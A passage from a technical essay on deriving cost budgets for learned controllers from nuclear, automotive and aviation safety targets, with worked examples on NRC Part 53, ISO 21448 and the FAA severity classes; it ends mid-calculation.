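The core-damage goal has stayed subordinate to the health objectives. The 1986 statement contained no numerical goal for core damage (NRC, 1997). In 1998, NRC staff discussed a proposal to make the core-damage goal a fundamental one (NRC, 1998). In 2000, the commissioners declined even to make preventing severe core damage a qualitative safety goal (NRC, 2000).

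The rules for new reactors have moved further from a fixed number. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) created an optional licensing route, 10 CFR Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. A draft of the regulation included the health objectives. In vote comments published by the NRC, a commissioner deleted them, arguing that the safety goals apply to plants in general and not to any particular plant.

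The final text, *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* in the eCFR (the online edition of American federal regulations), requires "comprehensive risk metrics" and objectives acceptable to the NRC. It gives no figures, so applicants propose their own. In its responses to public comments, the NRC says applicants may still use core-damage frequency, although "core damage" may have no useful meaning for a molten salt reactor. It also says no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) had likewise argued that a risk metric needs other safety limits alongside it.

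The details may change again. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a rule proposed in July 2026 would amend Part 53, among other regulations, and the NRC hopes to finalize it around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

An engineer who turns the American 10⁻⁴ into a hard budget for one controller therefore applies it more strictly than NRC policy does. Other countries do set limits. Gordon and colleagues list 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year in the Netherlands and 10⁻⁵ for new plants in Hungary. The 10⁻⁵ figure is also a common benchmark elsewhere.

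### Starting an episode at the event

Part 53 requires analysts to follow event sequences "from initiation to a defined end state", in the words of eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*. An episode can have the same boundaries. It starts when the initiating event happens and ends when the plant is either stable or damaged. If damage has a cost of 1 and everything else costs nothing, the expected undiscounted cost is the conditional core-damage probability, and the budget for event i is

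dᵢ = sᵢ × yearly target / fᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of the target given to that event. The shares can't add up to more than 1.

Unlike the direct conversion from an hourly rate, this formula does not include step or episode length. An episode may last 20 seconds or 20 hours, as long as it reaches an end state. If a time limit cut episodes short, slow accidents, such as a small leak that takes days to drain a tank, would go uncounted and the policy would look safer than it is.

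The budget depends heavily on where an episode starts. Suppose the grid loss in the example is allowed to cause 8 × 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents a year, and a learned controller restores power instead of the staff. If episodes start when the grid fails, the budget per episode is 8 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.04 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, which covers the diesels, the pump and the controller together.

The team could instead start each episode after the diesels have failed and while the steam-driven pump is running. The plant reaches that state 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. Pump failures already use 4 × 10⁻⁶ of the allowance, leaving the other 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the controller. The controller's budget is then 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.053.

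Showing with 98% confidence that the controller meets a budget of 0.053 takes about 70 episodes without a failure, compared with about 20,000 for a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The shorter test relies on accurate probabilities for the earlier branches. If the diesels fail twice as often as the analysts think, the plant will exceed its allowance even though the controller has passed its test.

The team also has to decide how to treat variants of the same event. A pipe may break in many places, and a CMDP normally averages over them. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* instead assumes the worst break size and location for most of its successful sequences. Testing a policy only on the worst break gives a cautious estimate, provided the analysts know which break is worst for that policy. A conventional cooling system usually performs worst on the break that places the greatest demands on it, but a policy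 may perform worst on one that was rare in its training.

### Two events with one average

Consider a target of 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year and two initiating events. Event A, the loss of a feedwater pump, happens once a year, and event B, a pipe break, happens once a century. An equal split allows each to cause 5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year. The limits are then

d for A = 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

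d for B = 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The limit for B is 100 times looser because B is 100 times rarer.

A training team might simulate equal numbers of both events, so that the policy gets enough practice on pipe breaks, and use a single budget. Averaging the two limits gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. All the policies below meet that budget exactly:

| Policy | Failure probability after A | Failure probability after B | Core-damage accidents per year | Compared with the target |
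|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both separate limits | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | On target |
| Fails equally often after both | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 times too high |
| Fails only after A | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 times too high |
| Fails only after B | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Half the target |

Training does not favour the last policy over the third. If taking risks after a pump failure brings more reward, for example by keeping the plant at full output, the policy will use its budget on those risks.

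Instead of setting separate limits, the team could keep the equal numbers but assign a cost of 1 to a failure after A and 0.01 to a failure after B, in proportion to the frequencies of A and B. Limiting the average cost to 5 × 10⁻⁶ then enforces the yearly target exactly. It also lets the policy take risks where they bring the most reward, whereas fixed shares may force it to avoid risks that would bring more reward. This seems the better method if the team trusts its frequencies.

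Separate limits reduce the effect of errors in the estimated frequencies. Under the weighted budget, a policy that never fails after A is allowed to fail after one pipe break in 1,000. If pipe breaks actually happen once a decade, that policy causes 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, while a policy with separate limits causes at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. With ten events that each have a tenth of the target, the same mistake about one event would raise the total only to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

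Both methods avoid having to wait for rare events. Supporting a target of 10⁻⁵ a year with 98% confidence by observing a plant would take about 390,000 years without an accident. Testing the separate limits takes about 780,000 simulated pump failures and 7,800 simulated pipe breaks, also without an accident. Running these simulations is much more feasible, although the result still depends on the simulator.

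### Frequency–consequence targets

Core damage is a yes-or-no outcome. Some regulators also set frequency–consequence targets, under which an accident may happen more often the less harm it does.

Part 53 takes this approach but doesn't fix the scale, so applicants have to define criteria for each event or category of events. The NRC points them to NEI 18-04, industry guidance from 2019 that sorts events by frequency. One commenter objected that these categories are arbitrary because nobody can verify very low frequencies from experience. The NRC replied that the method was well established and that the agency had already approved it, which doesn't answer the objection about verification.

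British targets show how the conversion works. Gordon and colleagues list the highest frequency that a new facility should have for accidents in each band of radiation dose to people off-site. (Their table labels the doses as sieverts, but the figures make sense only as millisieverts.) These figures guide regulators' decisions and are not strict legal limits. If one initiating event could use the whole allowance in every band, the limits on its outcomes would be:

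| Off-site dose (millisieverts) | Highest frequency per year | Limit for an event once in 10 years | Limit for an event once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 | None | None |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 | None | None |
| 10 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | None |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | None |
| Over 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

"None" means the event is rare enough that no limit is needed, even if every occurrence ends in that band. Each remaining limit becomes its own cost budget, and an episode that ends in that band incurs a cost of 1. The event that happens once in 10 years would have three budgets, and the rarer event would have one.

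The Dutch table works in the opposite direction, setting a dose limit according to how often an accident happens. For someone over 16, the limit is 1 millisievert if the frequency is between once in 10 and once in 100 years, and 10 millisieverts if it is between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years. These limits cap the result of an accident, which a budget on expected cost does not do.

Analysts can also loosen limits for individual events by dividing one event into several. Suppose they expect a certain accident once in 50 years, which puts it in the 1-millisievert band. If they divide it into three equally common variants, each is expected once in 150 years and its limit rises to 10 millisieverts, though the plant is unchanged. The budgets in the two-event example avoid this problem because their shares must add up to no more than 1. Part 53 should also prevent it, because it requires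 a measure of overall risk as well as criteria for each event.

### Events missing from the list

A sum over initiating events includes only the events that someone has thought of. A commenter on Part 53 wrote, quoting a National Academy of Engineering report, that new accident scenarios will always turn up. The NRC agreed and pointed to its requirement for a systematic search, which also covers events with little or no operating history. A guide to initiating events from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, includes expert opinion among the ways to estimate the frequency of rare events.

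Analysts have widened the search over time. Gordon and colleagues report that, since the Fukushima accident of 2011, analysts have paid more attention to combinations of hazards and to accidents that affect several reactors at once. This helps with future floods, but analysts made the change only in response to an accident.

An engineer might reserve part of the target for unlisted events. Reserving 20% of the 10⁻⁵ in the two-event example would lower the limits for A and B to 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ and leave 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for everything else. But if the policy always fails after an unlisted event, such events would have to happen less than once in 500,000 years for the reserve to be enough, and nobody could show that they are that rare.

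Defence in depth is a better answer to unlisted events. The NRC, in an earlier framework for new reactors, describes it as using successive measures to allow for uncertainty. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. A learned policy can't be relied on in the same way, because it may respond quite differently to an unfamiliar pattern of sensor readings than to the patterns in training. Protection against unlisted events therefore has to come mainly from conventional safeguards.

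Some plants could rely heavily on those safeguards. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the AP1000 would meet the NRC's safety goal even if its operators did nothing. If a learned controller replaced the operators and failed to act, the plant would therefore still meet the goal. The controller could still do harm by acting wrongly, for instance by shutting a valve that a passive cooling system needs, so the team would have to test for harmful actions as well as failures to act.

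### Events that weaken the safeguards

The branches of an event tree are not independent. In the grid example, the diesels fail with a probability of 0.002, but a flood that cuts the grid connection may also drown them. Suppose floods cause 1% of grid losses and always disable the diesels, while the later branches stay the same. Floods alone would then cause

0.04 × 0.01 × 0.145 = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year

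where 0.145 is the probability of core damage once the diesels have failed. This is five times the original total for all grid losses.

Analysts deal with this by giving the flood its own event tree, in which the diesels are already unavailable. The IAEA guide has a separate category for such common-cause initiators. For a learned controller, the flood becomes another kind of episode with its own budget. With 0.0004 floods a year and an allowance of 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, that budget is 0.0025 accidents per flood. It covers the controller and the steam-driven pump together. Because the pump alone fails in 5% of cases, no amount of training could meet the budget, and the plant would need better flood protection or a more reliable pump. A single average over all grid losses could have hidden this problem.

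With simulation, the team can run whole episodes and count how often the core is damaged instead of multiplying branch probabilities. But equipment in the simulator has to fail together as often as it would in the plant. Drawing each failure separately repeats the mistake of treating the failures as independent.

The limits for different events also interact because one policy has to meet all of them. Further training on pipe breaks may change how the policy responds to pump failures, so a retrained policy needs new evidence covering both.

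### Controllers that cause initiating events

Conditional limits take the frequency fᵢ as given. That is reasonable for an earthquake, but a controller can cause many other initiating events itself. Part 53 requires analysts to consider events that include human errors and equipment failures, and a learned controller's errors belong in the same group.

Suppose a policy runs the feedwater pumps harder to raise output, and event A now happens three times a year. The policy still meets both conditional limits, but the plant has 2 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year, twice the target.

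A policy can pass the test for event A by causing more of it. If the policy fails in a fraction 5 × 10⁻⁵ of pump losses, it exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. If it also causes nine harmless pump losses a year, its average failure probability drops to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the limit. The plant is no safer, because core damage following event A is still ten times as frequent as its share allows. The robot that waits in a safe corner to collect more operating hours lowers its average failure rate in a similar way.

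Practitioners reply that they keep their assessments up to date. Under Part 53, plants must revise them at least every five years to reflect changes to the plant and its performance data. Many regulators also limit the increase in risk from any single change. Gordon and colleagues report that Switzerland allows a change only if it adds less than 10⁻⁷ a year to the core-damage frequency, and that Hungary allows no increase at all. The two extra pump losses a year would add 10⁻⁵ a year, so a Swiss regulator would reject the new policy if the analysts had predicted its effect.

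Predicting that effect is the hard part. Five years of data would reveal the extra pump losses, because there would be about 15 instead of the five the analysts expected. But even if the policy made pipe breaks ten times as common, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in that time. The schedule is also slow for a policy that a team retrains every month. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) points out that, under Part 53, operators don't have to demonstrate continuously that they meet the risk objectives.

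A CMDP can address this with an added budget for normal operation. The policy incurs a cost of 1 each time it causes event A, and the direct conversion turns a yearly limit on these events into the budget. If the policy may cause one pump loss a year, the budget is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour of operation. One pump loss a year happens anyway, so the total rises to two, and the limit on failures after A has to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The team should also test the policy's response on a fixed set of starting states, chosen before training, so that the policy gets no credit for surviving the pump losses it causes.

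## The case for acceptance criteria broken down by driving scenario

An event tree starts with a disturbance, but a self-driving car can hurt someone without one. Even when every part is working, the car may be too slow to recognise a pedestrian in the rain. The car industry has a separate standard for this problem. Engineers who follow it decide how much risk from the car's driving is acceptable, and some researchers then work out how often each kind of error can be allowed in each kind of traffic. For a learned driving policy, this approach would mean a separate cost budget for each driving scenario.

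### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a brake controller, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a function that works as built but isn't good enough. This second subject is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that brakes without warning in heavy rain because sensor noise makes it register an object that isn't there. A driver close behind may not stop in time, even though nothing in the car has broken.

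The standard describes such harm as the end of a chain. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, illustrates its terms with a car that follows a truck carrying plates of ice:

- Functional insufficiency: the car is poor at recognising what a vehicle in front is carrying.
- Triggering condition: there is ice on the truck.
- Hazardous behaviour: the car does not increase its distance.
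- Hazard: the distance is too short.
- Hazardous event: ice falls off while the car is too close.
- Harm: the ice hits the car and injures people.

The falling ice can also start a second chain of events. If the car is bad at evasive manoeuvres, it may hit a car in the next lane, roll over or swerve into the path of oncoming traffic.

An acceptance criterion states how much of this risk may remain. A validation target states the test results the manufacturer needs to claim that it meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the only hazardous behaviour is braking for objects that don't exist. Another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those cases, and 2% of the collisions kill someone. One false braking in 10,000 then causes a death, so the car may brake falsely once per 1,000 hours. The validation target, at 98%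 confidence, is about 3,900 hours of driving without a false braking. Testing the criterion directly would take about 39 million hours of driving without a death.

ISO 21448 does not supply the acceptance criterion. According to Putze, it allows both qualitative and quantitative criteria, although all its examples are quantitative. One is a positive risk balance, which means causing less harm than human drivers do. Putze also criticises the standard's hazard evaluation for reducing severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions and ignoring exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises), without explaining why that is sufficient.

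ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine-learned parts of road vehicles. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for an AI component, checking its data, testing it and arguing that its remaining errors are acceptable. Its published scope gives no permitted failure rate for a trained model, so a team still has to derive one from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle.

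### Official figures

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but they must show that these vehicles pose no more risk than manually driven ones in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and lets manufacturers use other metrics if they can justify them.

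This figure equals the SIL 3 ceiling for PFH, but it measures deaths rather than dangerous failures, so a crash that kills two people counts twice and a crash that only injures people isn't counted.

Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre leaves the choice of metric just as open. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) list fatalities, injuries, collisions and impact energy as possible metrics, and mention rates per hour, per kilometre and per trip. They recommend comparing like with like, such as a robotaxi with a taxi. They also note that accident statistics include careless drivers, while the regulation calls for manufacturers to consider how competent and careful people drive. A manufacturer might therefore choose a stricter figure than 10⁻⁷. The guidance is voluntary and does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

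*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It added requirements for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h, including that the system avoid "all collisions" with road users or obstacles in its path. Taken literally, that is a cost budget of zero, which no finite number of tests could confirm. In practice, the approval authority sets pass and fail criteria for a list of test scenarios.

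Session notes from GlobalAutoRegs describe two draft UN regulations on automated driving that were due for a vote in June 2026. The drafts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), and less on strict pass/fail tests. The notes mention no numerical limit. A manufacturer could still use a failure rate in its safety case, but would have to defend the choice.

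### Why one total is not enough

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause from the regulation that requires acceptance criteria for individual scenarios as well as an overall validation target. The automated vehicle must not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

The two requirements can give different answers. Suppose human drivers and a learned policy cause these numbers of deaths per hour of driving (the figures are illustrative):

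| Scenario | Human drivers | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Another car cuts in | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A pedestrian crosses | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The policy halves the total number of deaths but kills three times as many pedestrians, so it meets the overall target and fails the scenario criteria. It would also satisfy the constraint in a CMDP with one budget for all driving. To enforce both requirements, the team would need a budget for each scenario, calculated in the same way as for an initiating event. If two pedestrians cross in front of the car every hour, the budget is 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per crossing.

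Rejecting a policy that would halve road deaths means allowing many deaths it would have prevented. The argument for rejecting it is that pedestrians would bear extra risk so that people in cars could be safer. That seems a good reason to keep separate limits for broad groups of road users, but a weaker reason to set limits for hundreds of narrow scenarios, since even an excellent policy will probably do worse than human drivers in some of them.

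Narrow scenarios also lack a reliable human benchmark. Ciuffo and colleagues say in the 2024 guidance that crash data are difficult to break down to match the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate. Databases record severity differently, and data on the worst accidents are scarce. A team may know how often drivers kill pedestrians in general, but not how often they do so on wet evenings at crossings without lights.

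For some scenarios, the EU regulation avoids the problem by specifying which collisions a vehicle must avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, the limit depends on the time to collision, meaning the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed. The automated vehicle has to avoid a collision if this time is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ the time it takes to start emergency braking and τ the time it takes to reach full deceleration. For an ordinary car, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds, so the limit at a closing speed of 60 km/h is 1.64 seconds. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, and its limit is 3.63 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

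This rule would make a good cost function. An episode starts when a vehicle cuts in, and the policy incurs a cost of 1 if it has a collision that the formula requires it to avoid. But collisions outside the rule can still kill people, so they have to count towards the overall target. Otherwise a policy could keep so little distance that most of its collisions fell outside the rule.

### Adding up scenarios

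Ciuffo and colleagues describe a "global residual risk" that combines the remaining risks from all scenarios. But they warn that simply adding them can lead to wrong conclusions, because most of these risks arise in rare conditions.

If every hour of driving belongs to exactly one scenario, and each scenario has the right weight, the expected number of deaths is the sum over the scenarios. Errors usually come from the list of scenarios, which may omit some or include ones that overlap. "Rain" and "cut-in" overlap, for example, so a crash after a cut-in on a wet road counts twice.

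Testing one problem at a time can also hide risk. Suppose low sun dazzles a car's camera and a metal barrier hides pedestrians from its radar. Each problem alone is harmless because the other sensor still detects the pedestrian, so a team that tests them separately finds no risk in either and estimates the total risk as zero. But when both problems occur together, as they could beside a barrier at sunset, neither sensor may detect the pedestrian.

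Yu and colleagues add the risks from different kinds of error, treating the errors as mutually exclusive. They argue that this is cautious because it can only overstate the total. That is true if the risk assigned to each error includes the harm it causes in combination with others, but not if the team measured each error with everything else working.

### From an accident rate to missed detections

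Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed worked example of breaking down a criterion. They start from a limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which an earlier thesis derived from American accident data, and calculate how often a car's perception system may fail to detect a vehicle ahead. Their basic formula follows the chain in ISO 21448:

λ = Σ P(error) × P(dangerous situation, given the error) × P(loss of control, given the situation) × P(harm, given loss of control)

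with the sum running over all kinds of error.

One model limits the size of errors in measuring another car's position, rather than their frequency. In it, a car at 130 km/h follows one at 80 km/h at the minimum safe distance of 109.4 metres, and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the following car has overestimated the distance, it hits the car in front. To keep the impact speed within 50 km/h, the position error in every measurement, not just the average error, must be at most 17 metres. A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit, since a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

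The criterion for missed detections limits how often they may occur. Yu and colleagues took pairs of vehicles from recordings of motorway traffic and simulated what would happen if the front one braked hard while the rear one failed to detect it for a time. The rear vehicle otherwise followed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules that includes a minimum safe distance. For each distance, they used the share of pairs that collided as the probability of a dangerous situation.

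Many combinations of limits would keep the total within 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, so Yu and colleagues chose the one that needs the least testing. For misses lasting one second, the limits are:

| Distance to the vehicle ahead (metres) | Permitted misses per hour | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25 to 50 | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50 to 75 | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
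| 75 to 100 | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,200 hours |
| 100 to 125 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 125 to 150 | 4.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,150 hours |
| 150 to 175 | 7.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,340 hours |
| 175 to 200 | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

The system is allowed to miss a vehicle in the farthest band about 300 times as often as one in the nearest, because a car that misses something 190 metres away usually has time to detect it later. A single limit for all distances would be needlessly strict for distant vehicles or too loose for nearby ones.

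The calculation is cautious in that the optimisation compares the limits with the full 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, in effect assuming that every missed vehicle in a dangerous situation leads to harm. It is less cautious in its scope, which is limited to a braking vehicle in the same lane and leaves out false detections because Yu and colleagues expect them to cause few collisions under RSS. This excludes one of their own examples, a car that brakes for a non-existent object in the rain.

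The limits are also easier to test than the accident rate. Showing with 98% confidence that a system meets the strictest limit takes about 770,000 hours of driving without a one-second miss at close range, compared with about 5.8 million hours for the accident rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A team can also record traffic once and run each new version of the perception software on the recording.

### A check that mixes frames and hours

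Yu and colleagues then used the limit for 25 to 50 metres to derive limits for individual detectors. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that measures each input's average contribution to a result, in this case the number of vehicles missed by a tracker. The tracker is a program that combines detections from a camera and a laser scanner and follows each object over time. Under the resulting limits, the camera's detector could miss 9.67% of objects and the laser scanner's could miss 3.49%.

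To check these figures, they ran the tracker 1,000 times on a test set of 5,793 frames, giving it detections with errors at the permitted levels. In 65 runs it missed one frame, and in 12 runs it missed two. They report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that the tracker meets its requirement.

The figures don't support this conclusion. The runs contain 89 missed frames out of 5.793 million, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a ninth of the reported rate. Both rates are above 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, so the tracker would fail even if the units matched.

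The units do not match either, because the miss rate is a share of frames and the limits in the table are per hour. Yu and colleagues don't give the frame rate of the test data, which come from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. At 10 frames a second, the usual rate for KITTI, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the reported rate is about five missed frames an hour. The recalculated rate is about one every two hours, and the limit is one miss in 170,000 hours. Even at one frame a second, the reported rate would be about one missed frame every two hours, still far above the limit.

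The limit applied only to misses lasting one second, or ten frames in a row at this rate. No run had more than two missed frames, so no such miss occurred. But the test set is less than 10 minutes long, and even if all 1,000 runs counted as new driving, they would total only 161 hours. That is enough to claim, at 98% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.024 per hour, which is some 4,000 times the limit. The check therefore can't show whether the tracker meets the requirement.

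### Runs of missed frames

Harm is much more likely to follow a run of missed frames than a single one. At 130 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres between frames. Suppose it would stop just short of a stationary obstacle by braking at 6 m/s². If it starts braking one frame late, it hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h. If it starts ten frames, or one second, late, it hits at about 75 km/h. Usually the car has more distance to spare, and a tracker can often bridge a single missing frame by predicting where the object has gone.

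A per-frame miss rate doesn't measure how often a detector misses several frames in a row. A detector that misses a dark car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because the picture has hardly changed. If misses were independent and affected 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of frames, the probability of missing ten particular frames in a row would be about 10⁻³⁹.

Let q be the probability that another miss follows a missed frame. With five missed frames an hour, there are 5 × (1 − q) separate runs an hour, and a run reaches ten frames with probability q⁹. The number of misses lasting at least one second is then

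5 × (1 − q) × q⁹ per hour

| Probability that another miss follows (q) | Average run (frames) | One-second misses per hour | Compared with the limit for 25 to 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,300 times below |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.9 × 10⁻³ | 830 times above |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.19 | 33,000 times above |

All three detectors miss the same number of frames, so a cost of 1 per missed frame would not distinguish between them. Training might even select the last one if it earned slightly more reward. A better cost function would add a cost once, when a run of missed frames reaches one second. The state would then have to include the number of frames missed so far in the run.

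The right length for a run also depends on the scenario. One second may be harmless when following a distant truck but far too long when a child steps off the pavement. A team that sets limits by scenario can choose a different length for each.

### Probabilities that depend on the system

A more basic objection concerns the multiplication in the chain. According to Yu and colleagues, Putze and four co-authors argued in a 2023 conference paper that ISO 21448 uses conditional probabilities incorrectly and relies on probabilities that do not depend on the system.

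The factors in a chain of probabilities can be multiplied only if each is conditioned on everything before it. The probability of losing control must therefore be conditioned on both the dangerous situation and the error that led to it, but the formula conditions it only on the situation. Leaving out the error makes no difference if losing control is independent of the error given the situation. Often, though, the cause of the error also makes the situation harder to control.

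Suppose it rains during 10% of driving, but 90% of missed detections happen in the rain. Once a dangerous situation arises, the chance of failing to control it is 1% on a dry road and 10% on a wet one. The average over all driving is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

but the average over missed detections is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.091

An engineer who used the overall average would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost five and permit too many missed detections by the same factor. Calculating separate limits for wet and dry roads would remove most of the error, which is a strong argument for breaking criteria down by scenario. This approach works only for causes that the team has identified.

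The probabilities also depend on how the car drives. The motorway recordings show the distances human drivers keep. An automated car that keeps a longer distance will get into fewer dangerous situations after a missed detection, and one that follows more closely will get into more, so a standard can't give one value for all cars. Putze and her co-authors proposed a more general chain, but Yu and colleagues note that neither they nor the standard explains how to obtain the probabilities.

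### From perception to a driving policy

Yu and colleagues assume that planning adds almost no risk, because they regard the planning software as mostly deterministic and think engineers can verify it thoroughly in simulation. For a car with a learned driving policy, this assumption leaves out the component that needs a budget. As the warehouse robot showed, a deterministic policy can still fail at an unpredictable time. In the example of the ice on the truck, the policy could have caused both the failure to increase the distance and the bad swerve, even if perception had detected the ice perfectly.

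The chain still works for a policy if a team replaces perception errors with hazardous behaviours, such as unnecessary hard braking, and calculates how often each may occur. In the false-braking example, the limit was 10⁻³ per hour, which converts to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per 20-second episode. That is 10,000 times the budget for deaths, and the behaviour would occur often enough in simulation for the policy to learn from it.

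But the larger budget relies on another car being close behind only 10% of the time. Unlike a perception error, a policy trained for reward may learn to brake hard mostly in traffic. For example, it could gain time by driving fast in dense traffic and braking hard when a gap closes. If another car is close behind every time it brakes, the policy can cause ten times the permitted number of deaths while staying within its budget. Separate budgets for light and dense traffic would prevent this, as would a higher cost for braking when another car is close behind.

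A learned policy can also invalidate the limits for perception. The limits in the table assume that the car keeps the distances required by RSS. If a retrained policy follows more closely and doubles the share of dangerous situations at every distance, the permitted number of missed detections halves, even if the perception software hasn't changed. Yu and colleagues advise developers to use their own planning system in the calculation. Developers using a learned policy would have to repeat the calculation after every retraining.

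Recorded traffic is less useful for testing a policy than for testing perception. A new detector can process an old recording because its output doesn't change what the camera saw. A new policy may brake earlier or change lanes, and the other drivers in the recording can't react. Ciuffo and colleagues accept simulation based on complete logs of real trips, but for a policy the result depends on how well the simulator predicts other drivers' reactions.

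Some policies map camera images directly to steering and braking without producing a list of detected objects, so there are no missed detections to count and the limits in the table don't apply. The team can still set limits on what the car does in each scenario, such as how often it fails to avoid a vehicle that cuts in but leaves enough time to react.

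## Whether one cost total can stand for a table of severities

Most of the budgets so far limit one kind of outcome, such as a road death or damage to a reactor core. Many controllers risk several kinds. An autopilot trained to save fuel might land hard enough to hurt passengers, dive so suddenly that it kills someone without a seat belt, or crash. A CMDP with a single budget adds the costs of all these outcomes, so the design team has to decide how much cost to assign to each.

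### Aviation's severity table

The FAA sorts failure conditions by the severity of their effects and gives each class its own limit, stated as an average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the flight crew | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ ("probable") |
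| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Too much distress or work to rely on them | 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") |

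A condition with no effect on safety has no probability limit. For minor conditions, the FAA gives the figure only for reference and doesn't require a calculation. The verbal terms describe what engineers should expect over the life of a fleet. A remote condition may occur several times among the aircraft of one type, but an extremely improbable one should never occur on any of them.

European rules use the same terms. *CS-25 Amendment 24*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) specifications for large aeroplanes, requires major failure conditions to be remote, hazardous ones extremely remote and catastrophic ones extremely improbable. In its guidance, extremely improbable means less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. EASA has since amended the specifications, and its *Regular update of CS-25* (2023) accompanied Amendment 28.

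Both agencies apply the limit to each failure condition separately, but an episode's cost adds up everything that goes wrong. If each catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the team bases the budget on the 10⁻⁷ per hour allowed for all catastrophic conditions together, a single condition can use the whole budget and occur at 100 times its own limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A budget based on 10⁻⁹ keeps every condition within its limit, but it permits only a hundredth of the rate allowed for all the conditions together.

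### If every event costs the same

Take one condition from each of three classes: a hard landing that injures passengers (major, 10⁻⁵ per hour), a sudden dive that kills one person (hazardous, 10⁻⁷) and a crash (catastrophic, 10⁻⁹). Suppose each event costs 1 and the team sets the budget to the sum of the limits:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁹ = 1.0101 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

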